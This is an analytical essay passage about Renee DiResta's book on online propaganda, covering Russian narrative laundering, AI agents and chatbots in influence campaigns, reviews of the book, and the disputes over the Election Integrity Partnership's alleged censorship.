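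Linvill, his Clemson colleague Patrick Warren and their co-authors have measured distribution more directly. Their study followed Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that spread invented stories about corruption by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, such as one in which his wife spent a million dollars on Cartier jewelry in New York. Jackson and Hendrix (2026) discuss the study with Linvill and Warren in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*.

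The researchers call the method "narrative laundering". The operators invent a story and place it online. They then use influencers, as a marketing company would, to bring it to communities that are likely to want to believe it. Real people, who may not know where the story came from, then repeat it. This closely resembles the process in DiResta's book, except that here the operators plan how the story starts.

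Each story contained a word that people had hardly ever used in connection with Zelenskyy, such as "Cartier" or "yacht". This let the researchers track a story by measuring the share of all X posts mentioning him that contained its word, before and after the story appeared. They tracked 11 stories over a year and a half. In the week after a story came out, it accounted on average for about 8 percent of all posts about Zelenskyy.

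The measure tracks attention, not belief. A keyword count would presumably include posts that mocked or debunked the story as well as posts that endorsed it. The researchers also chose well-documented stories, which may have spread better than the campaign's failures, so 8 percent could be too high for a typical attempt.

Linvill argues that attention may be what the Russians want. Politicians who see a story everywhere may assume the public believes it and act on that assumption, even if few people believe it. DiResta makes much the same argument in her maxim about trending topics. The study supports her view that influencers and crowds matter but does not isolate any contribution from AI. The method of laundering a story would work whether a person or a machine wrote it.

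### Agents and chatbots

DiResta's claim that distribution holds propagandists back may become less true if AI can do some of the distributing. Newer systems called agents can carry out a series of steps with little human help. In the Georgetown interview, DiResta said that such advances let fake accounts "go back and forth" with text, which greatly increases what covert campaigns can do on social media. She expects that generative AI may also allow more responsive fake personas and large-scale trolling that adapts to its targets.

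This would matter to the book's model because influencers depend on seeming relatable. To build that kind of relationship with followers, a propagandist used to need a person to keep up the conversation. If an agent can do it, one operator could run many accounts that seem friendly, and some might eventually gain real followers. The agents could also imitate a crowd by sharing one another's posts. Campaigns already buy or fake likes and shares to do this, but accounts that can hold a conversation would be harder to recognize as fake.

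The Iranian operation gives some reason for doubt, since its AI-written comments attracted so little attention. But these were batches of comments, and an account that spends months making friends in a small group might do better. Such an account might also score low on the Breakout Scale for most of that time, because the scale gives higher scores for wider reach and would tend to miss a strong influence on a few people.

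Chatbots fit the model even less well. A person who asks one about the news gets an answer without any influencer promoting it or any crowd passing it on. If the chatbot has drawn on a planted article, that article may reach people who would never have visited the site that published it. Outlets with hardly any readers could therefore be more useful to a propagandist than their traffic suggests. This effect would also be hard to measure. Warren could count posts about a yacht because they were public, but only the user and the company that runs the chatbot can see a private conversation.

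DiResta returned to the subject in October 2026 with *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, an article for Lawfare (DiResta, 2026). It begins with Iranian state propagandists who used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to write guiding principles for their campaigns and to help plan the funeral of Iran's Supreme Leader. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state media outlet, used Claude to write articles. According to the article's summary, generative AI has raised both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but whether those campaigns influence public opinion is an open question.

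## How did reviewers and critics receive the book?

Most reviews of *Invisible Rulers* were favorable, though several came from people with some connection to DiResta. Just Security's reviewer knows her professionally, and The Bulwark's had met her. Jonathan Rauch, who reviewed the book for The UnPopulist, disclosed that he and DiResta would soon speak on the same panel. Much of the hostile writing about DiResta concerns her work at Stanford, and some of it predates the book.

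Reviewers liked how clearly DiResta explains a technical subject. Just Security's reviewer thought a professor could build a seminar around the book, and The Bulwark's compared it to an engrossing college course and admired its catalog of influencer types. Rauch, a longtime defender of free speech, praised DiResta for writing about people rather than technology and for not looking for one big villain. In a Vox passage that Hendrix quotes, A.W. Ohlheiser described the book as part history, part analysis and part memoir. Kirkus Reviews found it more insightful than most books on the subject, and therefore more disheartening. Its reviewer also warned readers not to expect the usual ending about how to fix matters. That is a little unfair, because the last chapter proposes several remedies.

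Friendly reviewers also found faults. Just Security's reviewer thought the title made no sense for people as visible as influencers, and complained that the long middle section repeats the same points. In the blog review *Counterfeits in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Pennisi wrote that DiResta adopts popular terms "pretty uncritically".

The Bulwark's reviewer puts most of the blame on the crowd, since influencers, by DiResta's own account, mainly reinforce existing beliefs. The reviewer argues that bullshitters do well online "because people crave bullshit". DiResta might not entirely disagree, since she holds users partly responsible for what they share. But her remedies mostly change what platforms do, and they would have less effect on an audience that seeks out this material.

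### Did the internet democratize the media?

ZNetwork's reviewer, who writes from the radical left, rejects DiResta's claim that social media has "democratized" the distribution of information. DiResta thinks *Manufacturing Consent*'s account of corporate media has lost much of its relevance. The reviewer replies that although more people can speak, business owners and politicians still hold power and largely control which posts spread. The reviewer also complains that DiResta mentions economic inequality as a source of extremism and then drops the subject. The reviewer would rather have unions teach people about propaganda than rely on experts.

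The objection has some force. When Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, he gained control over its rules and ranking, which no influencer had. But ownership doesn't easily explain why an obscure user's posts about Sharpies spread so widely. Twitter's owners had no obvious reason to promote that rumor except that it kept users busy, which is also DiResta's explanation.

### Is there a "misinformation panic"?

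Other critics think researchers exaggerate how much falsehood people see online and how much it affects them. Ceren Budak and colleagues published *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* in *Nature* in June 2024, a few days before the book came out. They argued that exposure to false and inflammatory content is low on average and concentrated in a narrow fringe strongly motivated to seek it out. An earlier essay, the Social Science Research Council's *On Digital Disinformation and Democratic Myths* (2019), questioned the effects. Its example was Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that worked for Trump's 2016 campaign and had acquired a huge set of Facebook data. It reported that evidence of the firm's independent impact on voters was "basically nonexistent".

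Both pieces predate the book, but a reader commenting under Rauch's review applied this kind of argument to it. The commenter accused DiResta of prolonging an "elite panic", a phrase they credited to the free-speech advocate Jacob Mchangama. They also recommended the philosopher Dan Williams's skeptical essays and complained that DiResta wrote about a few bad actors instead of answering legitimate critics.

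Just Security's reviewer disagreed with the technology journalist Casey Newton, who had written that the "misinformation panic" might be over. The reviewer granted that not just anyone can manipulate a national audience, but called the book a refutation of the idea that the worry is baseless. The reviewer also quoted DiResta's own answer, that academics were debating whether social media or other media bore more responsibility "as if those systems were still distinct". She points out that people shouted an online slogan while they smashed the Capitol's windows on January 6, 2021.

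The two positions are closer than the word "panic" suggests. Average exposure can be low and the harm still serious if a small group acts on what it believes. But the riot does not show that social media gave people those beliefs, because many had also heard them from Trump and on television. DiResta also shares the skeptics' view of many foreign campaigns. In a September article, *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, DiResta (2026) recalled six networks that Twitter had connected to China and Iran. They posted 705,864 tweets aimed at the 2022 midterm elections, and 84 percent got no likes.

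### Father Coughlin and the policing of opinion

DiResta draws one precedent from the 1930s, when Father Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest who came to sympathize with the Nazis, had a huge radio audience. According to ZNetwork's reviewer, she suggests that people fighting extremist disinformation today can learn from the effort to get him off the air. The commenter under Rauch's review called her account misleading, citing the historian David Beito's *The New Deal's War on the Bill of Rights*. The commenter said President Franklin Roosevelt used the government's power over broadcasting licenses to bully nearly all critics of the New Deal off the radio, and did so "with glee", not regretfully as the book has it.

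Coughlin's removal from radio is consistent with both accounts. In 1939 the National Association of Broadcasters adopted a code that restricted the sale of airtime for controversial talk, and by the end of 1940 he was off the air. The code was the industry's own, but stations needed federal licenses, so they had reason to worry about what the government might do if they kept him on. Social media companies don't need licenses, but their critics raise the same question about how freely a company acts when officials want something removed.

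Nico Perrino of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, raised an objection that doesn't depend on government pressure. On the FIRE podcast *Debating social media content moderation*, he questioned DiResta and Rauch about her team's practice of reporting posts to platforms. He did not object to reporting a post that gave voters the wrong election day, since the law does not protect that kind of deception. But he said a claim that an election will be rigged is an opinion, however foolish, and he thought people objected to "the policing of opinion".

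DiResta replied that her team had no power over Facebook, that the platforms wrote their own rules, and that telling a company about a post was itself free speech. Perrino did not dispute her right to report posts, but whether researchers *should* report opinions is a separate question. Rauch suggested that the practice might trouble people less if outside groups listed every report on a public register. DiResta agreed that platforms had sometimes gone too far, and called their decision to block the hypothesis that COVID-19 came from a laboratory "a very bad call".

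### The charge of mass censorship

The reports Perrino asked about came from the Election Integrity Partnership, which the Stanford Internet Observatory ran in 2020 with a University of Washington center, the Atlantic Council's digital research lab and Graphika, a company that analyzes social media. Its analysts, mostly Stanford undergraduates, looked for false information about how to vote and for attempts to discredit the election without evidence. They logged each rumor as a "ticket" in project-management software. Election officials, outside groups and a State Department office could send tips, and the partnership invited both parties' national committees to send them too. The team sometimes reported posts that seemed to break a platform's rules.

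In *The “GEC Files” Don’t Show a Censorship Operation*, DiResta (2026) counts 639 tickets within the project's scope. Platforms took no detectable action on 65 percent of the links the project reported, labeled 21 percent and removed 13 percent. In *Who's Censoring Whom?*, a letter to the editor in the Washington Free Beacon, she put the number of links at about 4,800, including 2,890 tweets, and the share removed at 10 percent. By these figures, platforms removed roughly 500 to 600 posts.

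Mike Benz, who had worked at the State Department for about two months at the end of Trump's first term, gave a very different account. In November 2022 his organization, the Foundation for Freedom Online (2022), published a report arguing that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had outsourced censorship it could not legally carry out itself. Benz quoted Alex Stamos, the Stanford group's director, saying that the government "lacked both kinda the funding and the legal authorizations". He also quoted Stamos saying in August 2020 that he hoped to report disinformation to platforms and work with them "on taking it down". Benz claimed that the operation had led to 22 million tweets being labeled as misinformation. He thought it had affected hundreds of millions of other posts by pushing platforms to adopt stricter rules.

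Two journalists, Matt Taibbi and Michael Shellenberger, presented the case to Congress on March 9, 2023. They had worked on the "Twitter Files", internal company documents that Musk had given to selected writers. Taibbi's *Written Statement* (2023) described a formal system through which platforms received moderation requests from "every corner of government", and said many quasi-private groups did similar work. He called making lists of people with supposedly false opinions "digital McCarthyism". He argued that nobody should have the authority to settle what is true, because experts are often wrong at first.

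In *Why Renee DiResta Leads The Censorship Industry*, a profile in Public, Shellenberger calls DiResta the most persuasive advocate of government censorship. He cites her 2021 proposal for a federal "Center of Excellence" that would track emerging narratives and help agencies respond. He also accuses her of hiding a connection to the CIA, which DiResta says was an undergraduate fellowship that ended in 2004.

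### What the records show

The figure of 22 million came from a misreading. After the election, the researchers counted the tweets about the most widely shared rumors to see how far each had spread. They counted 822,477 tweets about Sharpiegate, for example, and Benz's report presented these as tweets the partnership had "throttled". According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Background on the SIO’s Projects on Social Media*, the project analyzed 22 million tweets and identified 2,890 as possible violations of Twitter's rules.

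On the day of the hearing, Taibbi tweeted that the partnership had "succeeded in getting nearly 22 million tweets labeled". The subcommittee's senior Democrat, Stacey Plaskett, later asked him in a letter to correct the record (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2023). She also pointed out that he had added an "A" to "CIS" in a Twitter message, so that it referred to CISA, the cybersecurity agency within DHS, instead of the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit. Taibbi admitted that mistake and deleted the tweet. DiResta says he has never corrected the 22 million figure.

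DiResta marked the paperback's release in August 2026 with *When Matt Taibbi Met Mike Benz*, in which she published a recording of a public audio chat held a week before the hearing. In the recording, Benz tells Taibbi that the partnership "censored 22 million tweets". DiResta argues that Taibbi then presented the claim to Congress as a finding, and that Congress cited him to justify a search for evidence. The sequence resembles the loop in her book, with Taibbi as the influencer.

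Type Investigations' *How ideas of a vast censorship network moved from the online fringe* (2026), a joint project with MIT Technology Review, gives this reading some independent support. The reporters found 13,475 accounts that had posted or reposted about the "censorship industry" or the "censorship-industrial complex" on Twitter, now X. Of these accounts, 71 percent did so only once, while Benz did so more than 440 times. Posts peaked in the month of the hearing.

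Other parts of the accusers' case are better supported. Stanford says in its fact sheet that the partnership "did not make recommendations to the platforms about what actions they should take". Taibbi (2025), in *How I Almost Went to the Clink Over One Letter*, quotes several messages that contradict this, including "We recommend Twitter remove the tweet as it is a fairly clear violation".

Calling the project "academic" also understates its ties to the government. Poynter (2022) reported that the idea began with four Stanford students interning at CISA, and that the partnership formed in consultation with the agency. Taibbi (2023) quoted a July 2020 email in which Graham Brookie of the Atlantic Council wrote that they had set up the partnership "at the request of DHS/CISA". Shellenberger (2023) told Congress that emails like this show that CISA created the partnership.

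DiResta maintains that the partnership took no direction from the government. An agency could have asked for the project without controlling its decisions, and the tickets show that analysts turned down tips from officials. Trump was also president at the time, and the partnership says his administration's lawyers approved the arrangement. That makes a plot against him less plausible, but officials' dealings with platforms would deserve scrutiny under any president.

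Benz's claim about rules could be true even though few posts were reported, because one policy change can affect far more posts than any list of links. DiResta says the platforms set their policies independently. Benz relies mainly on project members' boasts about their influence, which don't establish what the companies would have done without the project.

### Subpoenas, lawsuits and the end of the Stanford group

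Jim Jordan, the Republican who chaired the subcommittee, asked for the researchers' documents the day after the hearing and subpoenaed them in April 2023. In May, America First Legal, a group founded by the Trump adviser Stephen Miller, sued DiResta, Stanford and others. Its clients were Jim Hoft of The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing website, and Jill Hines, an anti-vaccine activist in Louisiana.

In a separate case, Missouri and Louisiana accused the federal government of pressing platforms to censor. On July 4, 2023, Judge Terry Doughty barred many officials from contacting the platforms about protected speech. DiResta (2026), in *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court*, says Doughty also invented a quotation in which she described the partnership as a way to "get around unclear legal authorities". RealClearInvestigations' *Documents shed new light on feds collusion with private actors*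 (2023) attributes the phrase "unclear legal authorities" to her, in describing the gap the partnership was meant to fill. The dispute therefore seems to be over the words "get around", which would imply that the partnership deliberately evaded the law.

The states' case reached the Supreme Court as *Murthy v. Missouri*. In June 2024 the justices ruled 6–3 that the plaintiffs lacked standing, because they had not shown that the officials they sued had probably caused the restrictions on their posts and were likely to do so again. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote in the Court's opinion that some of the lower court's findings were "clearly erroneous". The Court did not decide whether any official had violated the First Amendment.

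The Hines and Hoft lawsuit produced more evidence about the partnership. Doughty let the plaintiffs' lawyers obtain documents and testimony, then dismissed the case on July 1, 2026. Hines's content appeared in a single ticket, which an analyst had marked as outside the project's scope. Hoft's site appeared in 19 tickets, and the partnership reported some of that material to platforms. Doughty agreed with the defendants that there was no "factual basis" for concluding that they had coerced a platform into censoring the plaintiffs. His earlier ruling makes it unlikely that sympathy for the researchers explains this decision. However, the decision does not affect Perrino's objection, because the case was about coercion and involved only two plaintiffs.

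By then the Stanford group had gradually broken up. Stamos left in November 2023, and DiResta left in early June 2024, after Stanford did not renew her contract. On June 13, two days after her book came out, the newsletter Platformer reported that the university was dismantling the group. Taibbi (2024), in *A Rare Win for Free Speech?*, called this a "seeming win" for opponents of censorship. In a statement quoted in Nightingale's *Election disinfo research group Stanford Internet Observatory to shut down*, Stanford said it was "deeply concerned" that lawsuits and congressional investigations were chilling research. DiResta says the winding down began that summer and that the university later took down the group's website. She blames the political attacks for the loss of her job.

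### The State Department leak

In April 2025 the State Department closed the office that had succeeded its Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda. Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to expose the center's files. On August 21, 2026, Under Secretary Sarah Rogers posted some of them on X. She argued that the center could not itself target Americans' speech and had used the partnership for "censorship-by-proxy".

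DiResta answered that Jordan's committee had published the relevant tickets almost three years earlier. Of the 15 from the center, 13 named a foreign state outlet or one of its proxies. The partnership raised nine with platforms, and none contained a government request to censor anything.

Rogers's main example was a ticket about leaked video calls in which left-wing activists and federal employees discussed the coming election. The official who sent it had found tweets about the calls while looking for foreign propaganda, and explained that further investigation wasn't possible because Americans might be involved. DiResta presents the ticket as part of the center's foreign work, and notes that the same official soon reported that Russia's Sputnik was spreading the claims. But the official did pass Americans' posts to people who could look into them when the official could not, which is what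 Rogers objects to. Rogers's evidence of scale is much weaker. She cited nearly half a million tweets about the calls that the partnership had "tracked", but the researchers had counted them after the election to measure how widely people had shared the story.
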